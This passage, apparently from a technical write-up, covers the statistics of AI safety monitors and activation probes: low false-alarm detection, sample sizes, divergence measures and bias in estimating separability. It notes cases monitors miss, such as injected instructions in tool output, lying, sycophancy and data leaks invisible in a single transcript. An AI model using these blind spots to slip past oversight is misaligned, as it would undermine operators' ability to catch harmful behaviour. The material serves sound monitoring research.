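TPR = Φ((μ + z(FPR))/σ)

The ROC curve is then a straight line with slope 1/σ on axes marked in units of z. A wide spread of harmful scores gives a shallow line, so detection falls slowly as the operator tightens the false-alarm limit.

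### Two layers with the same AUROC

Harmful scores follow N(2,1) at the narrow layer from the earlier examples. Suppose they follow N(4.47,9) at another layer, which we will call the scattered layer. Benign scores follow N(0,1) at both layers. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2) at the narrow layer and Φ(4.47/√10) at the scattered layer, and both equal 0.921.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Detection, narrow layer | Detection, scattered layer |
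|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 4% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 68% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 76% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 86% |
| 22% | 0.77 | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 0 | 98% | 93% |

At the narrow layer, few harmful scores are far enough above 2 to pass a strict threshold. At the scattered layer, most harmful scores are above 3.09, but a substantial minority fall among the benign scores or below them, so even a lenient threshold misses them. The best possible detector at the scattered layer would also flag extremely low scores. This would raise its detection rate at 50% false alarms to 95%, still below the narrow layer's 98%.

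The two AUROCs are equal because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight. The scattered layer's large advantage below 22% cancels the narrow layer's small advantage across the much wider range above 22%. False-alarm rates below 0.1% have a thousandth of the weight in this average.

AUROC also measures how well a monitor can tell which of two cases is harmful when it knows that exactly one is. A real monitor receives one case at a time and doesn't know whether any of them is harmful. For the likelihood ratio, 2·AUROC − 1 is the total variation distance between the distributions of the pair in its two possible orders, benign first and harmful first. (Reid and Williamson's printed equation omits the rescaling.)

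Published results suggest that harmful scores often vary more than harmless ones. Gao's high-stakes monitor detected 64% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, well under the 5% limit. If the two sets of scores were equally spread, the monitor's AUROC would imply a detection rate of only 48% at that false-alarm rate. A second monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, had an AUROC of 0.935 and detected 72% at 2.4% false alarms, compared with the 57% that equal spreads would imply. The high-stakes comparison rests on very few false alarms, but in both cases the equal-spread formula would have underestimated the monitor's detection rate.

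### How many alarms are correct

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the operator allows 0.1% false alarms. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones and produce about 1,000 false alarms. A monitor reading the narrow layer catches 14 of the harmful requests, so about 1.4% of its alarms are correct. A monitor reading the scattered layer catches 68, which raises the share to about 6.3%. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

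The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that a request is harmful multiplied by TPR/FPR. For half of all alarms to be correct at this base rate, TPR has to be about 10,000 times FPR. The scattered layer reaches this ratio at a false-alarm rate of about 0.006%, where it still detects 58% of harmful requests. The narrow layer reaches it only when it detects fewer than 0.04% of them. Although the two layers have the same AUROC, only the scattered one could support an automatic block.

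Because nearly all traffic is benign, the share of traffic that a monitor flags is a close upper limit on its false-alarm rate, and the operator can measure that share without labels. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% for the final *Constitutional Classifiers++* system on production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of the new system's flags could be correct, and at most 2.6% of the earlier system's.

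### Measures for the low end

The simplest alternative to AUROC is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. A forum post, *PSA*, recommends that alignment researchers report it at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes so that the low end is visible. The recommendation comes from research on privacy attacks, where a serious attack that confidently extracts a secret from one person in a thousand can have the same AUROC as a minor one that does very slightly better than guessing on everyone.

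**Partial AUROC** is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average detection rate over the range. For false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%, the average is 26% at the narrow layer and 73% at the scattered one. Partial AUROC is less sensitive than a single point on the curve to where a few benign scores happen to fall, and a builder can also use it as a training objective.

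Gao tried this on the refusal monitor, training it to maximise partial AUROC from 0 to 10% false alarms. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone choosing between the two monitors by AUROC would have picked the one that did worse at that limit. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A version aimed at 5% false alarms reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

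Kramár and colleagues evaluated the Gemini probes by **weighted error**. This measure is sensible if the weights reflect both how bad each kind of error is and the base rate, but it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. For ordinary traffic, they weight false alarms ten times as heavily as misses, so the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 10. This gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6% at the narrow layer and 0.4% at the scattered one, both too high for an operator with a limit of 0.1%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this weighting also implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

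All of these measures depend on what counts as one case. Gao monitored an AI agent for signs that it was about to obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a task counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts. If the ten attempts are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% per task, so keeping false alarms to 5% of tasks requires a much stricter threshold. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, almost the same as the two layers above, but at that stricter threshold it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instructions.

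### How many benign examples a test needs

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of benign data. If n independent benign cases have a true false-alarm rate of p, the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate is about ±2√(p/n). To keep this within a fraction r of p, the builder needs

n ≈ 4/(r²·p)

According to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), measuring a false-alarm rate p to within a fraction r of its value takes n = 4/(r²p) benign samples, which is 64,000 for a rate of 0.1% and a margin of a quarter. The expected number of false alarms, n·p, is therefore 4/r², whatever the rate. That is about 64 false alarms for a margin of a quarter and about 16 for a margin of a half.

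Showing that a rate is below some limit takes fewer cases. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this is below 5%, a test without false alarms rules out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to tests in which a model produces no harmful outputs.

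| False-alarm rate | Benign cases for ±50% | Benign cases for ±25% | Benign cases for ±10% | Cases without a false alarm to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 | 29,956 |

The ± columns use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few false alarms. With 16 false alarms in 16,000 cases, the exact interval is 0.057% to 0.162%.

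The last column also gives the smallest number of benign cases a builder needs to set a threshold that guarantees the limit with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of scores. With only that many cases, the threshold has to be the highest benign score. Gao had only 23 independent benign task templates to calibrate a monitor of web-browsing agents. A limit of 10% requires 29 and a limit of 5% requires 59, so the monitor raised no alarms, although its AUROC was 0.874.

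Using only the minimum of 2,995 benign samples also reduces detection. A threshold set at the highest of their scores has an average false-alarm rate of about 0.03%, a third of what the operator allowed. At the narrow layer, this threshold would detect about 7% of harmful cases, compared with 14% at the allowed rate. A larger sample lets the builder choose a lower threshold with the same guarantee.

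Fitting Gaussians to a few thousand scores and extending the ROC curve to a 0.01% false-alarm rate would avoid the need for so much data, but the estimate would then depend on a part of the benign distribution that the builder has barely sampled. Suppose one benign prompt in 1,000 comes from a security researcher and scores like a harmful prompt at the scattered layer. A sample of 3,000 benign prompts would include about three of these. AUROC would fall by only 0.0004, but the threshold expected to give 0.01% false alarms would actually give 0.07%.

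### Monitors tested at low rates

The results for MULI, a toxic-prompt detector from 2024, are an early example of reporting at low false-alarm rates. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues built MULI by fitting a logistic regression to the scores that Llama 2 gives each possible first token of its reply. They used these scores because words such as "Sorry" become more likely after a toxic prompt, even when the model goes on to answer. The table gives the detection rates of MULI, Llama Guard (a separate safety model from Meta) and OpenAI's moderation service at each false-alarm rate on two sets of user prompts.

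| Test set | Detector | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | MULI | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MULI | 98.5% | 88.7% | 66.9% | 53.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama Guard | 93.4% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI moderation | 98.2% | 81.6% | 63.7% | 57.0% |

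On ToxicChat, the detection rates of MULI and Llama Guard differ by seven percentage points at a 10% false-alarm rate, but at 0.1%, MULI detects eight times as many toxic prompts as Llama Guard. Llama Guard detects more toxic prompts than OpenAI's service at a 1% false-alarm rate but fewer at 0.1%, so their ROC curves cross.

The detection rates in the last column, at a 0.01% false-alarm rate, are very uncertain despite their decimal places. ToxicChat's test set has 4,721 benign prompts, and 0.01% of that is less than half a prompt, so the column gives the detection rate with no false alarms in the sample. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.06%. The 0.1% column allows four false alarms, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 0.2%. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the curves for MULI and OpenAI's service appear to cross between 0.1% and 0.01%, but this depends on a few benign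 prompts and may be due to chance. MULI's lead over Llama Guard at 0.1% is far too large to be due to chance.

More recent work reports false-alarm rates as low as MULI's lowest. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that checks a model's reply as the model writes it. Across five benign datasets, the probe flagged an average of 0.04% of replies from Ling-3.0-tiny and 0.01% from Ling-3.0-flash. The report warns that nobody has fully checked these datasets for unsafe content, so some of the alarms may be correct. If one reply in 10,000 in these datasets were harmful, a monitor that made no mistakes would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the same as the probe's rate on Ling-3.0-flash.

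## Information present and information a probe can use

Total variation, KL divergence, the Bhattacharyya coefficient and the best ROC curve all describe the best possible detector for a representation. By that standard, no layer of a language model is better than the text the model reads, so a builder would never have a reason to choose hidden states. To compare layers, the builder has to measure only the separation that the monitor's type of classifier can use.

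### The data-processing inequality

According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on an observation can increase the divergence between its two possible distributions. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* proves this for every f-divergence, including total variation, KL divergence and the negated Bhattacharyya coefficient.

To prove this for TV, suppose a computation turns x into t(x), and a monitor flags certain values of t(x). Someone who has x can do the same computation and flag the same cases, so the best detector for x is at least as good as the best detector for t(x). For the other measures, the proof relies on the fact that a computation can only merge values. A merged value's likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the original values' ratios, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function.

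In the three-value example, merging B with C leaves TV at 0.60, because B and C are each more likely in harmful cases than in benign ones. Merging A with B reduces TV to 0.29 and raises ρ from 0.76 to 0.89, and no later step can separate A from B again. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives limits on AI evaluation from the same principle, that an observer must give the same verdict on any two inputs it can't tell apart.

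The text determines the hidden states of all tokens at layer 1, which determine those at layer 2, and so on. Separability therefore can't rise from one layer to the next when the hidden states of all tokens are included.

In principle, the information about the prompt doesn't fall either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, which random initialisation has no chance of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which one attention head copies the first token that differs between the prompts. They also prove that gradient descent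 doesn't move the weights into the exceptional set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee.

An unrestricted measure therefore gives the text and every complete layer the same score. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion about BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would measure a property of the language, not of BERT. Their probes were far from perfect. In six of eleven languages, BERT's vectors appeared to carry less information about parts of speech than word vectors that ignore context, although the true amount cannot be lower. The researchers called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

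### Why one token position can improve

Classes can become more separable at a single token position in deeper layers, because attention brings in information from other positions. Suppose every prompt has the same length and ends with the same formatting token. Before layer 1, the last token's vector is the same for every prompt, so its TV is 0. After attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, its TV can be as high as that of the whole prompt, but no higher.

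In theory, this rise could happen all at once. Nikolaou and colleagues' argument requires only one attention head, so it also applies to a model cut off after its first layer. The last token's unrestricted TV could therefore reach its maximum at layer 1 and stay there through the other 79 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Yet McKenzie and colleagues found that probe accuracy on that model kept rising until layer 30. The later gains must come from the information becoming easier for a probe to use.

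### Infinite divergences

A deterministic network maps each prompt to a single point. If no prompt occurs in both classes, the two sets of points don't overlap, so TV is 1, ρ is 0 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. This holds at every layer, whether the classes differ in harmfulness or only in punctuation. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves a similar result for continuous distributions. If each distribution lies on a surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, and the surfaces don't line up, both KL divergences are infinite even when samples from the two look very similar.

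The same difficulty affected research on how information moves through neural networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the mutual information between a deterministic network's input and one of its layers is constant when the input is discrete and, with common activation functions, infinite when the input is continuous. The values plotted in earlier studies varied only because those studies had first sorted each neuron's output into bins.

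Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the hidden states makes the KL divergence finite. For two points a distance r apart, it becomes r²/(2σ²), so halving σ quadruples it. The result then depends on the choice of σ as much as on the layer. Fitting a Gaussian to each class also gives a finite answer, but it describes the fitted Gaussians rather than the points.

### Separability for a given class of monitors

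The usual repair is to consider only the decision rules that the monitor can use. If H is a class of rules, such as all linear probes with all thresholds, Xu's restricted total variation is

TV_H = the largest TPR − FPR of any rule in H

The highest balanced accuracy within the class is ½ + ½TV_H, by the same proof as for unrestricted TV. Researchers in domain adaptation, who study classifiers trained on one kind of data and applied to another, call essentially the same measure H-divergence. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that it becomes ordinary TV when the class is rich enough. H-divergence can also be estimated from samples if the class isn't too complex, whereas *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states that no finite sample is enough to estimate unrestricted TV for arbitrary distributions.

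Restricted TV does not obey the data-processing inequality. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state indicates whether a claim is true and another indicates whether the model affirms it. The model lies when the two disagree. Both kinds of honest answer are equally common, as are both kinds of lie. A rule that checks for disagreement makes no errors, so TV is 1. A linear probe can only separate one of the four combinations from the rest, or split them into pairs that each include an honest answer and a lie. At best it catches half the lies with no false alarms, so TV_H is 0.5 and its highest balanced accuracy is 75%. If a later layer computes a coordinate for disagreement, TV_H rises to 1 and TV stays at 1.

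Only a nonlinear computation can produce this rise. A linear probe applied after a linear step is equivalent to some linear probe applied before it, so rotating or rescaling hidden states can't produce the rise. Like unrestricted TV, restricted TV can be a poor guide at low false-alarm rates, so a builder with a 1% false-alarm limit should compare representations by the highest detection rate that any rule in the class reaches at that limit.

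### Linear probes and Fisher's ratio

TV_H has a simple formula when the monitor is a linear probe and both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ. Let Δ be the difference between the class means. For a probe with weights w, the scores in each class are Gaussian with variance wᵀΣw, and their centres are wᵀΔ apart. The distance in standard deviations is d(w) = wᵀΔ/√(wᵀΣw). As with any two Gaussians of equal spread, the largest TPR − FPR is 2Φ(d(w)/2) − 1, which rises with d(w). The best probe therefore maximises

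d(w)² = (wᵀΔ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Fisher's ratio is the squared distance between the average scores divided by the variance within each class. Its maximum is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, the squared Mahalanobis distance, which the probe reaches with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ. In this case, restricting the probe to linear rules does not reduce its performance, because the best possible rule is linear.

Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, and the classes differ by one standard deviation in the first and not at all in the second. A probe that reads only the first coordinate has a distance of 1 and detects 9% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best probe subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate, which cancels some of the noise in the first. It has a distance of 1.67 and detects 25% of harmful cases at the same false-alarm rate. A designer who measured each coordinate's separation on its own would see no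 reason to keep the second one.

When the two classes have different covariances, builders usually put the average of the two matrices in the denominator of Fisher's ratio, and the ratio no longer determines TV_H. For the Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3, Fisher's ratio is 0, but a single threshold still achieves a TV_H of 0.24. The two classes in the lying example also have the same mean, so Fisher's ratio is 0 although TV_H is 0.5.

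### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a more general measure of what a limited observer can learn. Let V be a family of predictors that each assign probabilities to the label Y. The V-information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family V can reach by reading X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible predictor, this difference is Shannon's mutual information, which computation can't increase. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing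 from it. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that computing a feature from the data "can only make existing information more usable".

If V consists of logistic regressions and the two classes are equally common, H_V(Y) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and H_V(Y|X) is the logistic loss of the best linear probe. Since H_V(Y) is the same for every layer, ranking layers by the held-out logistic loss of linear probes is equivalent to ranking them by V-information, apart from estimation error.

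Fisher's ratio corresponds to another choice of V. When the predictors are linear regressions with fixed Gaussian noise, V-information equals the share of the label's variance that they explain, R², times that variance. With equally common classes,

R² = d²/(d² + 4)

where d² is the maximum of Fisher's ratio with the average covariance. The two therefore rank layers identically even if the classes aren't Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption matters only for converting the ratio into an error rate.

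V-information and restricted TV can differ widely. In the lying example, the best logistic regression assigns a probability of one half to every case, so the V-information is 0, even though a linear rule achieves 75% balanced accuracy.

### What a training loss selects

A similar discrepancy arises between training losses. Suppose a loss function φ assigns a score α the penalty φ(α) in a harmful case and φ(−α) in a benign one. At each value of the representation, the best score minimises p1·φ(α) + p0·φ(−α). The minimum, divided by p0, depends only on the likelihood ratio and is a concave function of it. Summing the minima over all values gives a constant minus an f-divergence, so the layer with the lowest achievable loss is also the one with the largest matching f-divergence. Nguyen and colleagues derive the pairs of losses and divergences in the table. The last two columns give the lowest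 possible losses, with equal priors, for Representation A (blank half the time) and Representation B (wrong 20% of the time).

| Loss | φ(α) | Matching divergence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 if α ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | Total variation | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | Total variation | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Exponential | exp(−α) | Bhattacharyya | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Squared | (1 − α)² | Triangular discrimination | 0.50 | 0.64 |
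| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−α)) | Capacitory discrimination | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Capacitory discrimination is the sum of the KL divergences from each class to the average of the two. Only the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, ranks B as better, as the 0–1 error does. Neither KL divergence between the classes matches a loss of this type, because the two directions differ, so no such loss always ranks layers by their Stein exponents.

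These matches assume that the classifier can compute any function of the representation. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* acknowledges a long-standing criticism that the usual guarantees for surrogate losses are of little use for restricted families, and the lying example shows that they can fail badly for linear probes. In that example, under any convex loss of this type, a linear probe that scores every case 0 does at least as well as any other. Even hinge loss, which matches TV when the classifier is unrestricted, then indicates no separation. A builder should therefore compare layers by held-out detection rates, not training losses, and shouldn't assume that training finds the best linear rule.

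### Three sources of error

Xu uses restricted TV to split a monitor's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy (BA) into three parts:

1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA)

The first term is the irreducible error, which no monitor that reads this representation can avoid. The second, the knowledge term, is the accuracy that is available from the representation but that no rule in the monitor's class can achieve. The third, the utilisation term, is the gap in accuracy between the monitor and the best rule in its class.

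If a linear probe in the lying example reached 70%, 25 points of its 30-point shortfall would be due to knowledge and 5 to utilisation. More training data could recover at most the 5 points lost to utilisation. Recovering the other 25 would require a nonlinear probe or a later layer. "Knowledge" is a slightly misleading name for probes, because what limits them is the shapes of boundary they can draw.

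Xu's experiment on leaked personal details isolates the utilisation term. When every leak showed the wrong type of value, the nine language models averaged 60.9%, against 100% for the 20-line program. The program had a list of valid values for each field and the models didn't, but general knowledge of what addresses look like is enough to catch these leaks. TV_H is therefore 1, and the whole 39.1-point gap is due to utilisation. Xu gave only seven of the models the instruction that closed 61% of the gap. Their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, and Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16.2 points.

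A control experiment isolates the knowledge term by using a leaked value of the right type that the test program had chosen in advance to mark a leak. TV was again 1, because someone who knew the program's choice could catch every leak. General knowledge did not help, so TV_H was 0, and the models averaged 49.8%.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make a similar split for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They prove that reading this reasoning can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most √(2I) over reading the prompt alone, where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the label, given the prompt. Even 0.02 nats would allow a gain of 20 percentage points. An actual monitor can lose accuracy by misjudging which answer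 the reasoning leads to (the "information gap") or whether that answer is harmful ("elicitation error"). Despite its name, the information gap is a failure to interpret information that is present, so it differs from Xu's irreducible term.

### Misbehaviour that one transcript cannot reveal

In some cases, the irreducible term accounts for the entire error, as with the leaks that Xu's monitors could detect only at chance. The assistant had two plausible values to choose from, one belonging to the user and one to another customer. The values were assigned to the two customers at random, so correct answers and leaks had exactly the same distribution.

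Sycophancy can be equally invisible. An honest assistant agrees with a user who is right, while a sycophantic one agrees with any user. Xu kept only transcripts in which the assistant agreed and arranged them to look the same for both assistants. The monitors scored 49.6%. Exposing the difference requires running the assistant again with the opposite opinion in the prompt.

For leaks, the equivalent is a second run with different data for the other customer. Monitors told to imagine this run and compare the answers stayed at 50.4%, and the value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Giving them a real second run raised the average to 65.8%, and also telling them to compare the two runs raised it to 90.0%. On sycophancy, monitors given both the second run and the instruction averaged 83.9%, but one model stayed at 50%.

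Hidden states may help here, although Xu's monitors didn't read them. By the data-processing inequality, hidden states can't contain more information than everything the model reads, but that can include system prompts and retrieved documents that a transcript omits. If the other customer's record was in the model's context, a probe might detect that the answer came from it.

Detecting sycophancy in a single, known model means determining whether it would change its answer to a given prompt if the user's opinion changed. A detector with the model's weights and unlimited computation could find out by running the model again with a different user opinion. The hidden states from the original run are useful in practice if they make it easier to predict whether the answer would change.

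### The value of the original computations

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with anecdotes from people asking whether they had been in the wrong. Four models answered each question with one of two tokens and no written reasoning, once with a hint from the user and once without. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

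Each monitor was a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable changes to the model's weights. It became active only after the conversation ended and could use the stored computations for every token and layer. The researchers first confirmed that such a monitor can detect information that exists only in the hidden states. They inserted a random vector into Qwen3-14B with a positive or negative sign, and the monitor learned to identify the sign.

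The researchers then compared monitors that read the original run with monitors that read altered versions of it. One version paraphrased the user's message, another put the whole conversation into one message without changing the text, and a third added a system prompt. They trained a separate monitor for each version to predict the original model's behaviour. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs. The answer-confidence baseline uses only the difference between the original model's log probabilities for the two possible answers.

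| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased message | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original computations outperformed the best altered version by at most 0.014. This advantage is about as large as the variation between training runs, but it appeared in every model and in a second task, in which a coding agent received an injected instruction to accept a pull request.

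The data-processing inequality helps explain the pattern. Paraphrasing discards the exact wording, on which the model's behaviour partly depends, and reduces AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. The other two alterations keep the wording, and therefore all the information, so the monitor can recover most of what it needs by processing the text again. The remaining difference of about 0.01 reflects how usable the information is.

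The original run matters more for some questions than the average suggests. For these questions, paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without a hint, and therefore the correct label. All the predictors did worse on them, and the AUROC of answer confidence was as much as 0.275 lower than on the other questions. Monitors trained on the original run had the highest average on these questions for every model, often by a comparatively large margin. The original run also helped Qwen3-14B's monitors predict the effect of a hint before the model had seen it.

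These results may understate how useful the original hidden states are to an ordinary probe. A LoRA adapter can use the language model's own layers to recompute what an altered transcript implies. A linear probe can use only the coordinates of the hidden state it is given, so it depends much more on the model having already computed those implications.

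## Estimating separability from activations

The measures above all depend on P0 and P1, which a builder knows only through samples. A typical sample has a few hundred or a few thousand labelled hidden states, each with thousands of coordinates, and usually includes fewer harmful examples than harmless ones. At this size, sampling noise alone can make two classes with identical distributions look almost perfectly separable.

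### Separation that comes from noise

Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and that benign and harmful cases have the same distribution. A builder computes the mean of 500 examples from each class. In every coordinate, each sample mean has a variance of 1/500, so the difference between the two means has a variance of 0.004. The squared distance between the means is the sum of 4,096 squared differences, so its expected value is 4,096 × 0.004, or about 16.4. The builder therefore measures a distance d of about 4 standard deviations. The equal-prior error formula, Φ(−d/2), then predicts an error of about 2%, while the true error is 50%.

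With m dimensions, a true distance d, and n0 benign and n1 harmful examples, the expected squared distance is

d² + m(1/n0 + 1/n1)

The second term is always positive because the calculation squares the noise before adding it up, as the neuroscience methods paper *Representational models* explains. The smaller class contributes most of the term. With 10,000 benign examples and only 50 harmful ones, the term is 82 and the predicted error is about three in a million. Collecting more benign examples would barely change either number.

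The table gives the error that the formula predicts for identical classes when the builder knows the covariance. Every entry should be 50%.

| Dimensions | 50 examples per class | 500 per class | 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| 100 | 16% | 38% | 46% |
| 4,096 | Below 0.0001% | 2% | 26% |

Layers of the same width have the same expected bias, so the bias may not change their ranking. But joining two layers doubles the bias, which makes the joined representation look better even if the second layer adds no information. The bias also makes a category of misuse with few examples look easier to detect than one with many.

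Estimating the covariance increases the bias. With 500 dimensions and 500 Gaussian examples per class, noise in the means adds 2.0 to the squared distance, and inverting the estimated covariance roughly doubles that. The covariance term of the Bhattacharyya distance is even more sensitive to estimation error. For two identical Gaussians with 100 dimensions and 500 examples each, its estimate is about 2.8 instead of 0, which implies a classification error of at most 3%. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) states that both terms need bias correction.

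Training accuracy is no better as a guide, because a linear probe in m dimensions can fit any labelling of up to m + 1 examples without error if they are in general position (no accidental alignments). Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recall Thomas Cover's result for larger samples with random, balanced labels. A linear probe can almost certainly separate the classes if there are fewer than two examples per dimension, and almost certainly can't if there are more. For 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 8,200 examples. Candès and Sur calculate that it rises to about 16,000 if 90% of the labels are the same, as they might be when harmful examples are scarce. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 training examples and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe on averaged hidden states could have fitted almost any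 labelling.

### Gaussian formulas with a shrunken covariance

Neuroscientists compare noisy patterns of brain activity and have a remedy for the bias in the means. They split the data into two independent halves, A and B, compute the difference between the class means in each half, and replace the squared distance with

Δ_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_B

The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so its contribution averages to zero. *Representational models* calls this the crossnobis estimator and notes that it is unbiased if the covariance estimate is correct. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the crossnobis estimate averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, whereas the ordinary formula gives 16.4. The estimate can be negative, which means that the builder has found no difference.

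The covariance is harder to estimate. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the sample covariance S has no inverse, because the examples have no variance within classes in more than 3,000 directions. *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024) replaces S with the identity matrix or with its own diagonal. Both choices ignore correlations between coordinates, so they miss any gain from using one coordinate to cancel the noise in another.

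Shrinkage is a compromise. The estimator of Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, as *Covariance Estimation* (2012) presents it, is

Σ̂ = α1·I + α2·S

The sample covariance S is right on average but unstable, so Ledoit and Wolf's method averages it with the identity matrix, which is stable but usually wrong. The method estimates the best weights from the data, so the builder has nothing to tune. The resulting estimate keeps the eigenvectors of S and pulls the variances along them towards a common value (*Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025)).

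Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, report that this captures most of the possible improvement when there are many dimensions relative to examples or when the true variances are similar. Hidden states can have extremely unequal variances. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found a layer in which 1% of the dimensions accounted for 99.9% of the sum of the squared activations.

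Suppose that 1% of directions have a variance of 1,000 and the rest have a variance of 1. The average is about 11, so moving every variance 10% of the way towards it raises the small variances from 1 to about 2. A harmful signal in a low-variance direction then contributes half as much to the squared distance as it should. The shrinkage weights minimise the error in the covariance matrix, which depends mostly on the large variances, but the distance uses the inverse of that matrix, which depends mostly on the small ones. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before shrinking reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

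### Projecting to fewer dimensions first

With 10 dimensions and 500 examples per class, the bias in the squared distance is only 0.04. A builder can therefore project the hidden states onto a few directions and apply the Gaussian formula to the projections. By the data-processing inequality, projection can't increase the true separation, so an accurate estimate after projection is a lower bound on the separation in the full hidden state.

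Principal component analysis, the usual method for reducing dimensions, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It can't overfit the labels because it ignores them, but it discards the signal if harmful and benign cases differ along a direction with little variance. Using the labels to choose the directions avoids this problem but reintroduces the bias unless the builder scores the projection on fresh data. In the example with identical classes, projecting the 1,000 examples onto the line between the two sample means leaves the classes 4 standard deviations apart. New examples projected onto the same line show no separation.

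Some projections remove only redundant information. Aksoy and colleagues studied the logits (final scores) of small classifiers. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the classifier's probabilities, so they subtracted one logit from the others and dropped it. A middle layer of a language model has no direction that is so obviously redundant.

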